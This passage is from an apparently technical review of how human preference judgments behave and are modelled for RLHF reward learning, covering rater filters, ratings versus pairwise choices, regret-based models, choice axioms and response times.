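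That would still be a substantial change, though PluriHarms is an unusually sensitive test. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request at 11 levels of harm and aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle five. Many of these requests have ratings near 50, where a small shift can flip the label.

### Who the filter removes

A person with real views can have an inconsistency ratio near 1. Suppose Carla and Dan each rate five requests about privacy and five about money, with each set ranging from mild to severe. Carla scores each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity. Dan scores every privacy request 80 and every money request 20. Carla's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is about 1. Dan's ratio is 0 because his ratings don't vary within a theme. The filter would keep Dan and could remove Carla, even though she took severity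 into account and he rated only by topic.

People did notice such differences in PluriHarms, where the ratings correlated at 0.59 with the harm level Li and colleagues intended for each request. Some of what Ghafouri and colleagues measured as inconsistency is therefore probably a response to real differences.

The filter is also more likely to remove lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unstable raters are biased towards permissiveness. But a rater can have a low average and a high ratio because they have a definite opinion about where harm begins. If they object only to the worst requests, they will give mostly low scores and a few very high ones within the same theme.

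The filter doesn't seem to disproportionately exclude any demographic group. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower ratings, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. A filter can still remove a point of view that cuts across these groups. It can also keep raters who consistently answer the wrong question, such as those who take "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency checks can't detect this kind of error.

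Asking people to rate the same requests again would largely settle whether the filter discards real opinions, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. It would be discarding them if the less consistent half gave the same scores a few weeks later, whereas widely varying scores would show that Ghafouri and colleagues are right about this group. They recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20, which they estimate would add 5–10% to the cost. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model.

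### Ratings against pairwise choices

Developers can ask raters to score each reply separately or to choose between two replies, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for prices or choices. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on replies from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. People scored single replies from 1 to 7 in one task, and in another they saw two replies and chose the first, the second or "equal". The researchers converted the scores into comparisons, so a reply scored 5 beat one scored 4, and checked these against the direct choices.

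The two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, and on 59% of about 42,000 pairs when GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks. Pressing the three buttons at random would produce 67% disagreement.

Much of this disagreement comes from ties. About 80% of the replies scored above 4, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. If two replies both get a 7, the scores count as "equal", so any choice between them counts as a disagreement. Someone whose preference is too slight to show on the seven-point scale would look inconsistent. Outright reversals, in which the lower-scoring reply wins the comparison, must therefore be rarer than 58%. Disagreement between people could also contribute. In a separate check of the pairwise task, a fourth person matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

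Bansal and colleagues found signs of a systematic difference between scores and direct comparisons. People tended to give higher scores to replies that contained more information, but to prefer the more accurate reply when comparing two directly. As with the bets, the form of the question seems to change which features matter to people. Scores and comparisons also disagreed more often when the replies were similar in quality, where a small change in emphasis can change which one people prefer.

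The format also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several replies from Alpaca. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained system beat plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the margins were 4 points for the choice-trained system and 5 for the score-trained one. That one-point difference is tiny, but a developer who evaluated the systems only by choices would have concluded that choices are the better training data.

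### Whether practice reveals a stable preference

Plott later replied to the psychologists with the *discovered-preference hypothesis*, which is that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. If so, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide to their preferences, and experiments full of unfamiliar questions will exaggerate how unstable those preferences are.

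Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They had people price bets in an auction where the best strategy was to state what a bet was truly worth to them. After five rounds, the predicted reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind. When people priced bets individually, under a procedure like the one with the roulette wheel, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but not in the fifth. Repetition alone therefore seems to matter less than what people learn from a market.

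The auction result could mean that people discovered what the bets were worth to them, or that they picked up the going price from the other bidders. To test which is right, an experimenter could have separate groups practise in markets with different prices. It would favour discovery if the groups ended up with the same preferences and applied them to new bets weeks later, and construction if each group's preferences followed the prices in its own market. Two students refused to change their answers even after Lichtenstein and Slovic showed them how they could lose money, which is some evidence against discovery, but nine others did change theirs.

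Even if Plott is right, RLHF raters rarely get the kind of feedback he had in mind. A bidder finds out how much a bad price costs, but a rater who prefers a reply containing a mistake usually doesn't learn of the consequences.

### A 75% choice as a weak preference

Another approach is to use the logistic choice rule and treat an inconsistent rater as having a weak preference. Suppose a rater chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time. On the *random-utility* reading, the value the rater assigns to each reply fluctuates, and A's is usually higher. The rule converts 75% into a gap of ln(3), or about 1.1, between the replies' average values, which can then be used in training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that the same formula also covers raters who have no preference and raters who respond to something irrelevant.

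The first group distorts comparisons less than ratings. A rater who picks at random chooses A half the time, which the formula treats as a sign that both options are worth the same, so random answers shrink the estimated gap without reversing it. In ratings, random answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale. If 70% of raters give a request 80 and the rest answer at random around 50, the average falls to 71.

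Raters who respond to something irrelevant are harder to deal with. Suppose a rater always chooses A under one wording of the question and picks at random under another. If the developer uses both wordings equally often, this rater also chooses A 75% of the time. But if the developer uses only the first, the data will show a completely consistent preference for A.

Preference reversals are hard to explain with the simplest random-utility model. If choices and prices came from the same fluctuating preferences, people should favor the P bet about equally often in both tasks. In the first experiment, they chose it in 51% of choices and priced it higher in 12% of price comparisons. More flexible models can reproduce this gap by drawing a new preference for each price, but only if preferences fluctuate in ways that are hard to justify. Collins and James instead combine random choice with an effect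 of the response format. The balanced reversals that remain after practice in a market are much easier to explain as random fluctuation.

An experimenter could test the random-utility interpretation by asking people to make the same comparison many times, varying the wording and the positions of the options. If people choose A about 75% of the time under every condition, a weak preference is the natural explanation. If the rate stays close to 95% under one wording and 55% under another, people are responding consistently to each wording, but no single difference in utility between A and B explains both rates.

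## Which account predicts choices between trajectory segments

Even if people form their preferences on the spot, they may do so in a regular way. The van experiment by Knox and colleagues tested whether people comparing clips of behaviour come closer to adding up the rewards or to judging the decisions.

### Lessons, comparisons and a quiz

Knox and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only workers with at least 100 completed jobs and an approval rating of at least 99%. Subjects read the rules a few at a time, and in between they steered the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They then played two games on the map that appeared in the clips, compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each, and finally took the quiz on the rules.

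The quiz had seven questions, and the researchers dropped anyone who scored below 4.5 points. They picked that cut-off after looking at a histogram of the scores. The cut-off and the rule against favouring sheep collisions together reduced the sample from 143 people to 50.

Two of the quiz questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering the brick area is ever a good choice. The correct answer is yes, because the best route can go through either. Someone who judges each step by its immediate penalty is more likely to say no, so the quiz may have removed a few of the people whose choices partial return would have fit best. The effect is probably small, because a subject who got only those two questions wrong would still have passed with 5 points.

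Knox and colleagues also left out every "can't tell" answer. Fifty people who judge 40 to 50 pairs each should give between 2,000 and 2,500 answers, but only 1,812 remained, so subjects presumably pressed CAN'T TELL for between 9% and 28% of the pairs. In many of those pairs it was probably hard to see which van drove better, and the regret account is most likely to fail on such pairs.

### Picking pairs on which the accounts disagree

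Most random pairs of clips cannot distinguish the accounts, because both accounts favour the same clip. Knox and colleagues therefore listed every three-move clip on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair they calculated how far the clips differed in partial return and in the change in state value from start to end. They sampled pairs across the range of both differences and took many from the region where partial return and regret predict opposite choices.

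Choosing pairs on which the accounts disagree makes the experiment far more informative than one using a random sample of the same size. However, the size of either account's lead applies to these selected pairs. In an ordinary training set, the accounts would agree more often, so the choice between them would affect fewer predictions.

This stage supplied 1,437 of the answers. A program that learned rewards from them under the partial-return account did very badly, so the researchers collected a second batch only to help it. The second batch supplied the other 375 answers, although an appendix gives the number as 311.

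Some of the new pairs compare a clip that ends the game with one that doesn't. Others compare a clip that ends the game with only the last one or two moves of the same clip. For example, if the van reaches its destination in three correct moves on plain road, the full clip earns 48 and the last move alone earns 50. Partial return therefore favours the shorter clip, while both clips have a regret of 0. The second batch may have changed the fit of either account, but the researchers did not choose it to favour regret.

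### Holding the summed reward constant

If people ignore the values of the states where a clip starts and ends, two pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return should get the same split of answers. In both of these example pairs, the left clip earns 1 less than the right one, and the predictions use the rewards as given.

| Left clip | Right clip | Share choosing left under partial return | Share choosing left under regret |
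|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination (−3) | Three moves away, ending on a coin (−2) | 27% | 99% |
| Three moves away from the destination (−3) | Three moves towards it, passing over a coin (−2) | 27% | under 1% |

Knox and colleagues tested this on their data by comparing only pairs with the same difference in partial return. Two differences, −1 and −2, each had more than 30 answers and included some pairs in which regret favoured one clip and some in which it favoured the other. In both groups, people chose a clip more often when its state value had improved more than the other's. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

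If people only added up the rewards, the correlation would be close to zero. A value of 0.3 is less weak than it sounds, because the correlation could not have reached 1 when each answer can only be left, right or the same, while differences in state value can take many sizes. The p-value is too low because its calculation assumes that all answers are independent, but each person gave about 36 of them. Still, this is the cleanest evidence in the study that people respond to something beyond the rewards on screen. It doesn't show whether they respond to where the van started or only to where it ended up, because the test combines the two.

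### How well each account fits

Knox and colleagues compared whole preference models by fitting each one to nine-tenths of the answers and scoring it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. An appendix adds their more general formula to the comparison, with its three weights fitted to the answers.

| Preference model | Cross-entropy loss | Steady accuracy with the same loss |
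|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Weighted sum of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 76% |

The last column converts each loss into an equivalent accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is 74% confident about every pair, and right 74% of the time, gets a loss of 0.573. The models' confidence varied from pair to pair, so these percentages are not their actual hit rates.

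Regret's lead over partial return is 0.047 in log-likelihood per answer, or about 85 over 1,812 answers. If the answers were independent, the whole dataset would be about e⁸⁵, or 10³⁷, times as probable under regret as under partial return. The answers aren't independent, but regret would still be ahead after a large correction for that.

Regret does much less well as an explanation of how people choose. It removes only 17% of the coin flip's loss, compared with 11% for partial return. Some of the remaining 83% must be due to randomness, and some to a fault in the regret account, since the weighted sum does better with the same information. The data could help to separate the two, because the 1,812 answers cover only 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs went to more than one person. The rate at which those people disagreed would give a rough limit on how well any model can predict the choices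 if it ignores who is answering.

### Half credit for a good start

The best-fitting weights were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for the partial return and 0.32 for the end value. Dividing by the weight on partial return gives −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The regret account predicts −1, 1 and 1, while the partial return account predicts 0, 1 and 0. Subjects gave a van's final position almost as much weight as the money it had made, which is a serious problem for the partial return account. But they corrected for where the van had started only about half as much as the regret account predicts.

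This puts them midway between regret and Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which ignores the start. The two accounts made clearly different predictions for the choice between a van that wastes two moves near its destination and a van that makes two correct moves farther away. The fitted weights predict an almost even split, with 51% preferring the van that started closer.

An average weight of one half could mean that everyone corrects partly for the start, or that half the subjects correct for it fully and the other half not at all. Fitting the weights to each person separately could distinguish these cases, though 36 answers per person is not many for estimating three weights.

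The weights are also small in absolute terms, which keeps the predictions closer to an even split. In the example of the detour for a coin, the weights predict that 72% of people choose the direct route, compared with 95% under regret with the rewards at face value.

Knox and colleagues also added a fixed chance that a subject answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but estimated it from the data instead of setting it at 10%. To their surprise, this did not change the loss of any of the three models. One likely reason is that they had already removed every subject who preferred a sheep collision. Allowing for random answers helps most with mistakes to which a model assigns almost no probability, and preferring a sheep collision was the most obvious of these.

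The researchers tested their variant without the start value only by measuring how well a van drove after learning from the human answers. Regret did as well or better at every amount of data, but that comparison doesn't show which of the two predicts the answers better.

### What else could explain the lead

These data are solid evidence that regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does. But the experiment can't show that regret specifically explains those choices, because on a map without chance events, change in expected return fits them equally well.

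Subjects who simply liked to see the van head for its destination would give similar answers too. The best plan from every square on this map is to reach the destination, which a red marker shows on screen, so a van that gets closer to the marker usually gains state value. These subjects would therefore seem to be judging decisions, even if they hadn't thought about the best route. Knox and colleagues regard the difficulty of finding the best moves as a tough test for regret, but that difficulty also makes this shortcut more attractive. A map on which the best route first leads away from the marker would distinguish the shortcut from regret.

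Teaching subjects the rewards helps to rule out the possibility that they privately add a point for each move towards the destination when they sum rewards. Someone who did this would give answers much like those of a person who judges by regret, but nothing in the lessons suggested such a bonus. The teaching can't rule this out completely, because the researchers could check whether subjects knew the rules but not whether they used exactly those values when they compared clips.

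The lessons may also have encouraged people to look ahead. Subjects had just played whole games trying to make money, so a clip that stops one move short of the destination probably looked valuable to them. Raters given Christiano and colleagues' instructions, which ruled out looking ahead, may well answer differently.

The question on the screen matters for the same reason. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the first experiment in their later study followed the 2022 procedure and asked "Which shows better behavior?", so Knox and colleagues probably used that wording too. The word "behavior" directs attention to what the driver did, and a subject could reasonably pick the van that drove better even if they would prefer the other clip when asked which they liked. From the 2022 data alone, it is hard to tell how much of regret's lead came from this word.

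### Control groups with a more neutral question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested ways of changing how people answer. Each of their experiments included a control group that was not pushed towards any account, which shows how people answer with little or no influence. The table gives the share of answers that each account predicts correctly if the predicted choice is always the clip with the better score.

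| Control group | Question | Correct under partial return | Correct under regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van, 2022 procedure | Which shows better behavior? | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Van, 10 people | Which path do you prefer? | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Van, 9 people | Which path do you prefer? | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Spaceship, 10 people | Which path do you prefer? | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret predicts choices best in every row, but the control group from the 2022 procedure adds little evidence because much of its data may be the same as the original experiment's. The control group had 42 people in one stage of data collection and 8 in a second, where they judged 375 pairs. The original experiment also had 50 people and, by subtraction, 375 second-stage answers, and the total number of answers differs by only 19 between the two.

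On the practice maps, subjects in this group saw the "opportunity cost" of their route, which is its regret in dollars, and the best score they could have made from the start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they taught these subjects by the 2022 procedure. If the subjects in the original experiment saw the same display, they learned about regret before they gave their preferences, which could explain part of regret's lead in that experiment.

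The remaining groups are much better evidence because their training favored partial return. While these subjects practised, the screen showed their "score so far", which is the partial return, and nobody taught them to calculate how much worse a route was than the best one. The question was only which path they preferred. These subjects came from a different recruitment site, Prolific, and regret still predicted their answers better than partial return did, by 13 to 15 percentage points. So neither the word "behavior" nor a display of regret can fully explain regret's advantage.

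The spaceship game shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the van's particular rewards. A ship crosses a grid towards the earth, and each move subtracts 5, or 15 in an asteroid field. Gold nuggets add 3, space junk subtracts 1, and the worst ending subtracts 100. But the game resembles the van game in that the ship heads for a visible destination, so a simple liking for progress would again look like regret. The subjects had also learned the van game first.

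All these groups are small. A lead of 15 points among ten people is about 70 answers, and a few subjects with strong habits could account for much of it. The researchers also dropped 9 of the 19 people who started in the ten-person van group and 11 of the 20 in the nine-person group, mostly for a poor quiz score or a preference for the worst ending, as in 2022. They describe the two control conditions as identical, which leaves open whether some people are in both.

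The accuracy figures may also exaggerate regret's lead. Partial return often predicts a tie where regret predicts a preference. If the scoring counts a predicted tie as wrong whenever the subject chose a clip, these ties lower partial return's accuracy. Cross-entropy loss is fairer in this respect because it treats a tie as a 50% prediction. By that measure too, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the choices of subjects in the spaceship control group matched regret more closely than partial return.

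In the van and spaceship groups that answered the neutral question, both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the start value cancels. These groups' choices therefore confirm that people look beyond the end of a clip, but they can't show whether people give half credit for a good start, as the 2022 weights suggest.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of tasks. The two studies share several researchers, and all their subjects looked at small grids with fixed rules and a visible goal. Someone who watches a robot arm, or reads half of a long conversation with a chatbot, is much less able to tell what the best next step would be. People might then rely on what they can see, which would favour partial return, or on guesses about the future that are consistently wrong.

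### Adding chance to the van's world

For one further control group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced chance events by adding tunnels to the van's map. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, with no extra penalty. Entering a tunnel is a good choice far from the destination, where almost any exit is an improvement, and a bad one close to it. The tunnels make it possible for regret and change in expected return to differ.

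Ten people answered the neutral question about pairs from this map. Change in expected return predicted 67.8% of their answers and regret predicted 65.9%. With 50 pairs per person, the 1.9-point gap amounts to at most about ten answers, which is too few to favour either account.

The test was also weaker than it sounds. It was modelled on earlier experiments in which most clips showed three random moves, and a van that moves at random will often miss the tunnels. The two accounts make the same prediction whenever neither van in a pair enters a tunnel. The most informative pair would show two vans entering the same tunnel, with one coming out beside the destination and the other on the far side of the map. For that pair, regret predicts an even split, while change in expected return predicts that most people choose the van that comes out beside the destination.

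## Whether choices fit a single scale with random error

Every preference model that Knox and colleagues fitted to the van data gives each clip a single number for its worth and treats choices those numbers don't predict as random error. Nearly all RLHF makes the same assumption. If people's choices don't fit a single scale, a better way of calculating that number won't fix the model.

### Three models of error

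In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that how good an option seems varies from moment to moment around a fixed average, following a bell curve. In his model, people pick whichever option seems best when they choose, so the random error is in how they perceive the options. The simplest version assumes that all the curves are equally wide and that one option's fluctuations are unrelated to another's.

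In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each option a positive strength and set the chance of choosing A over B to A's share of the two options' combined strength. An option with strength 2 is chosen over one with strength 1 two times in three. If each option's strength is exp(u), this is the logistic choice rule. The formula describes how often people choose each option, but not why they err.

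In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of choosing A rather than B don't depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a strength, and people choose it with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on offer. In this model the strengths are fixed and the choice itself is random. With only two options, Luce's rule is the same as Bradley and Terry's.

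The assumed shape of the random error makes little difference to most data. With suitable scaling, Thurstone's bell curve predicts 72% where the logistic rule predicts 73%, and both predict 88% when the gap in worth is twice as large. They differ more on easy questions, where the gap is large. At five times the first gap, the logistic rule predicts one wrong answer in about 150 and the bell curve one in about 600. An experimenter would need thousands of answers to easy questions to tell the two apart, and accidental responses might outnumber the errors that either rule predicts.

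### Two testable predictions

In all three models, people choose A over B more than half the time only if A has the higher worth. So if they usually choose A over B and B over C, they must also usually choose A over C, a property called *weak stochastic transitivity*. The Bradley–Terry model makes a more specific prediction, because its odds multiply. If people choose A over B two times in three and B over C two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so they should choose A over C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

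The other prediction, *independence from other options*, is Luce's axiom itself. If A and B are equally good, people choose each half the time. If a copy of B is added, Luce's rule gives each option a third, even though someone who wanted A before has no new reason to give it up. Thurstone's model can avoid this result if the worths of B and its copy rise and fall together.

Comparisons of two clips never test independence directly, because there is no third option. Independence matters when raters pick the best of several replies, or when a program learns from a demonstration by treating it as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have taken.

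### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations of transitivity. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects read the prize as a number but saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in black between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. He expected the same subjects to take the better chance when choosing between a and e, where the difference in black is easy to see. He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. People who follow it choose by one attribute unless the options are too close on it, and then they choose by another.

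He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose answers showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, the student played one of the chosen gambles for money.

One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the multiplication rule, the odds of choosing a over e should have been about 385 to 1, but the student chose a only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he considered the violations statistically significant for five of them. Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When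 asked whether this could make his choices circular, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

Because Tversky selected his subjects, his experiment could show that some people make circular choices but not how common such people are. He also gave a short version to 36 other students, and 13 met the criterion he had used to select the original eight. When he widened the gaps in probability, only six did, and when he narrowed the gaps in payoff, eight did. About 16% of students answering at random would meet the criterion, or between five and six out of 36. So only the original gambles produced clearly more circular patterns than random answering would.

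### A cycle that nobody holds

Tversky counted a student as preferring a to b if the student chose a more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this treats a person's answers over five weeks like votes, and that majorities can go in circles when no voter does. Suppose three people rank three clips:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
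|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | A | B | C |
| Farid | B | C | A |
| Grace | C | A | B |

Eva and Grace prefer A to B, Eva and Farid prefer B to C, and Farid and Grace prefer C to A. Each clip beats another by two votes to one, so the pooled answers form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

A program that fits a single scale to these votes has to give all three clips the same value, so its loss is 0.69, no better than a coin flip. Predicting the two-to-one split in each comparison would give a loss of 0.64. A program given each voter's identity could reduce the loss to 0.

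The same thing can happen within one person. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, an academic meets her student on three days each week, after teaching in a different building each day. The student offers her two of three possible meeting places, and she picks the nearer one. Her three rankings of the places by distance match those of Eva, Farid and Grace. Over a term, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although she applies one sensible rule throughout.

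Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker claim, that people have some consistent ranking every time they answer but not always the same one. This still limits what their choices can look like. If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, each preference fails at most 10% of the time. Both must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the person also prefers A to C. In general,

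P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This condition is called the *triangle inequality*. The academic's cycle satisfies it, but lies exactly on the limit. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, violates it, even though those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

The student who chose a over e 15% of the time came close to satisfying the inequalities. This student went against the four preferences between neighbouring gambles 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time, which adds up to 75%. All four preferences could therefore have held together as little as 25% of the time, so the student had to choose a over e at least 5 times out of 20, but did so only 3 times. A shortfall of two choices can easily be chance, and Regenwetter and colleagues found no significant violation (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students violated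 the inequalities significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, they found only one significant violation even of weak stochastic transitivity.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five: an updated version of Tversky's set, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Two of the 54 sets of choices, both from the same person, violated the inequalities significantly, and chance alone would produce two or three such violations.

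This is good evidence that people rarely violate the triangle inequality with such gambles, but weaker evidence that they have a consistent ranking at every moment. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations drawn at random from everything the inequalities exclude. Many of those would be more extreme than a person is likely to produce, so the test may be worse at detecting mild ones. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fits most people's choices well, and many of them violate weak stochastic transitivity as the model predicts.

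The dispute matters less than it seems for fitting a single scale, because Bradley and Terry's model and Thurstone's bell curves both rule out majority cycles, whatever causes them. Even though the academic is never irrational, no fixed worths for the three meeting places can reproduce her choices.

An experiment can also create cycles by forcing people to choose. Someone who is indifferent between three options and picks at random in each of the three comparisons produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A button for ties, like SAME in the van game, avoids this problem.

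### Near-duplicate paths

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested independence with paths across a small grid. Robotics researchers often apply Luce's rule to whole trajectories, using exp(reward) as each trajectory's strength, and call this the *Boltzmann rule*.

In the control condition, 40 people chose between a path that passed an obstacle on the left and its mirror image on the right. A third path went through the obstacle, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Nineteen people (47.5%) chose the left path. Another 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path.

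Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between the left path and each right-hand path should stay at 19 to 21. With three paths on the right, the left path's share should fall to 19/(19 + 3 × 21), or 23%, but 41% chose it.

The correction that Bobu and colleagues propose divides each trajectory's strength by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

probability ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity to all available trajectories

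Similarity is highest for identical trajectories and falls towards zero as they become less alike. Suppose all four paths have the same reward, and the three on the right count as identical. The left path resembles only itself, so its total similarity is 1 and it keeps its full strength. Each right-hand path has a total similarity of 3, so it keeps a third of its strength. Together, the three right-hand paths count as much as the left path, which has a 50% chance of being chosen.

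This rule predicts that 47.5% of people in the experiment would still choose the left path. The observed 41% doesn't differ significantly from that prediction (p = 0.4), but it does differ from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05). These tests treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. A rough calculation that allows for its uncertainty raises the p-value for the Boltzmann rule to about 0.08. Neither rule explains why people favoured one of the right-hand paths over the other two.

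Differences between people could also produce this result. Suppose 47.5% of people firmly prefer the left and everyone else firmly prefers the right. Extra paths on the right would then hardly change the left path's share, even if each person followed Luce's rule exactly. Someone who values the left path 5 points above each of the others would still choose it 98% of the time. Each participant saw only one set of paths, so the data can't show whether individuals treat similar paths as one option or differ in which side they prefer.

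To judge which trajectories are similar, the correction also needs a list of features to compare and a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bobu and colleagues choose the setting automatically, by finding the value that best describes the spread of a sample of trajectories. In their simulations, programs inferred rewards more accurately when they assumed the rule that the simulated people followed, whichever rule that was. The case for the correction therefore depends on whether real people choose the way it assumes, and the evidence that they do is one choice from each of 77 people.

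### Slow choices and weak preferences

Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce all model which option people choose but not how long they take. *Drift-diffusion* models, which psychologists developed to explain both, describe a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence:

1. The person starts with no evidence either way.
2. Evidence builds up towards the better option at an average rate v, the difference in worth, but it jitters randomly along the way.
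3. When the evidence for either option reaches a threshold a, the person chooses that option.

Errors happen when the jitter carries the evidence to the wrong threshold. The chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is the logistic rule again. The average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if the options are equally good, where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With a threshold of 1, and time in arbitrary units, the model predicts:

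| Gap in worth on the logistic scale (2av) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.20 |

A slow choice suggests near-indifference because evidence drifts only weakly towards either threshold when the options are valued almost equally. But the table shows that decision times add the most information about strong preferences. Gaps of 6 and 10 produce almost identical choices, but the decision time is 40% shorter at a gap of 10.

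According to *ResponseRank* (2025), people infer how strongly others prefer one option to another from how quickly they choose. If a friend instantly picks tea over water but hesitates before picking juice over water, you would probably guess that the friend prefers tea to juice, although the two choices alone don't imply this.

People may also choose slowly because they are cautious. A person with a threshold of 2 needs more evidence before deciding than someone with a threshold of 1. If both have a rate of 0.5, the more cautious person takes 3.3 times as long but picks the better option 88% of the time instead of 73%. A program that treated slowness as indifference would get the comparison between these two people backwards.

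Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimate one person's preferences from both choices and decision times. They code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. Under the model, the result is v/a, so quick and consistent choices indicate a strong preference. In their example, customers of an online shop skip almost every product, so the choices are nearly all the same. But a customer who skips one product instantly and another after some thought probably likes the second better.

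Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three existing datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's data, then had a learning program question the simulated participant and try to find the best option within a time limit. In all three datasets, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times. However, the simulated participants follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results show how much response times help if the model is right. They also warn that response times may be unreliable in online work, where people's attention wanders.

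Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, analysed real choices between money now and money later, and report that response times improved predictions of those choices. They note that even experiments that don't study response times often record time stamps, so researchers could apply such methods to data they already have.

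### Errors and differences between people

Suppose 70% of raters choose reply A and 30% reply B. Everybody may slightly prefer A and choose it 70% of the time, or 70% may always choose A and the rest always B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap of 0.85 between the replies' scores in both cases. One answer from each person can't distinguish the cases, but asking everybody twice could. If everybody slightly prefers A, 58% of people will give the same answer both times (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas if preferences are fixed, everybody will.

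*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement *noise* if it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and *signal* if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Researchers can reduce noise by improving the task, but they should record and analyse signal.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. It used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. The researchers read cases of disagreement and sorted them by cause. Most came from requests that people could reasonably interpret in different ways, or from different tastes in style, such as how long a reply should be. This sorting depends on the researchers' judgement, since a careless answer can look like an unusual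 taste.

Removing unreliable raters won't neatly separate the two kinds either. Ghafouri and colleagues plotted how inconsistently each rater in PluriHarms scored similar requests and found a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of unreliable raters to remove.

Pooling people who disagree can also reverse the estimated preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 point on the logistic scale and 20% prefer B by 6 points. On average, people prefer B by 0.4 points. But people choose A 59% of the time, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gives a preference for A of 0.34 points. Collecting more choices won't correct this error, because the choices barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B.

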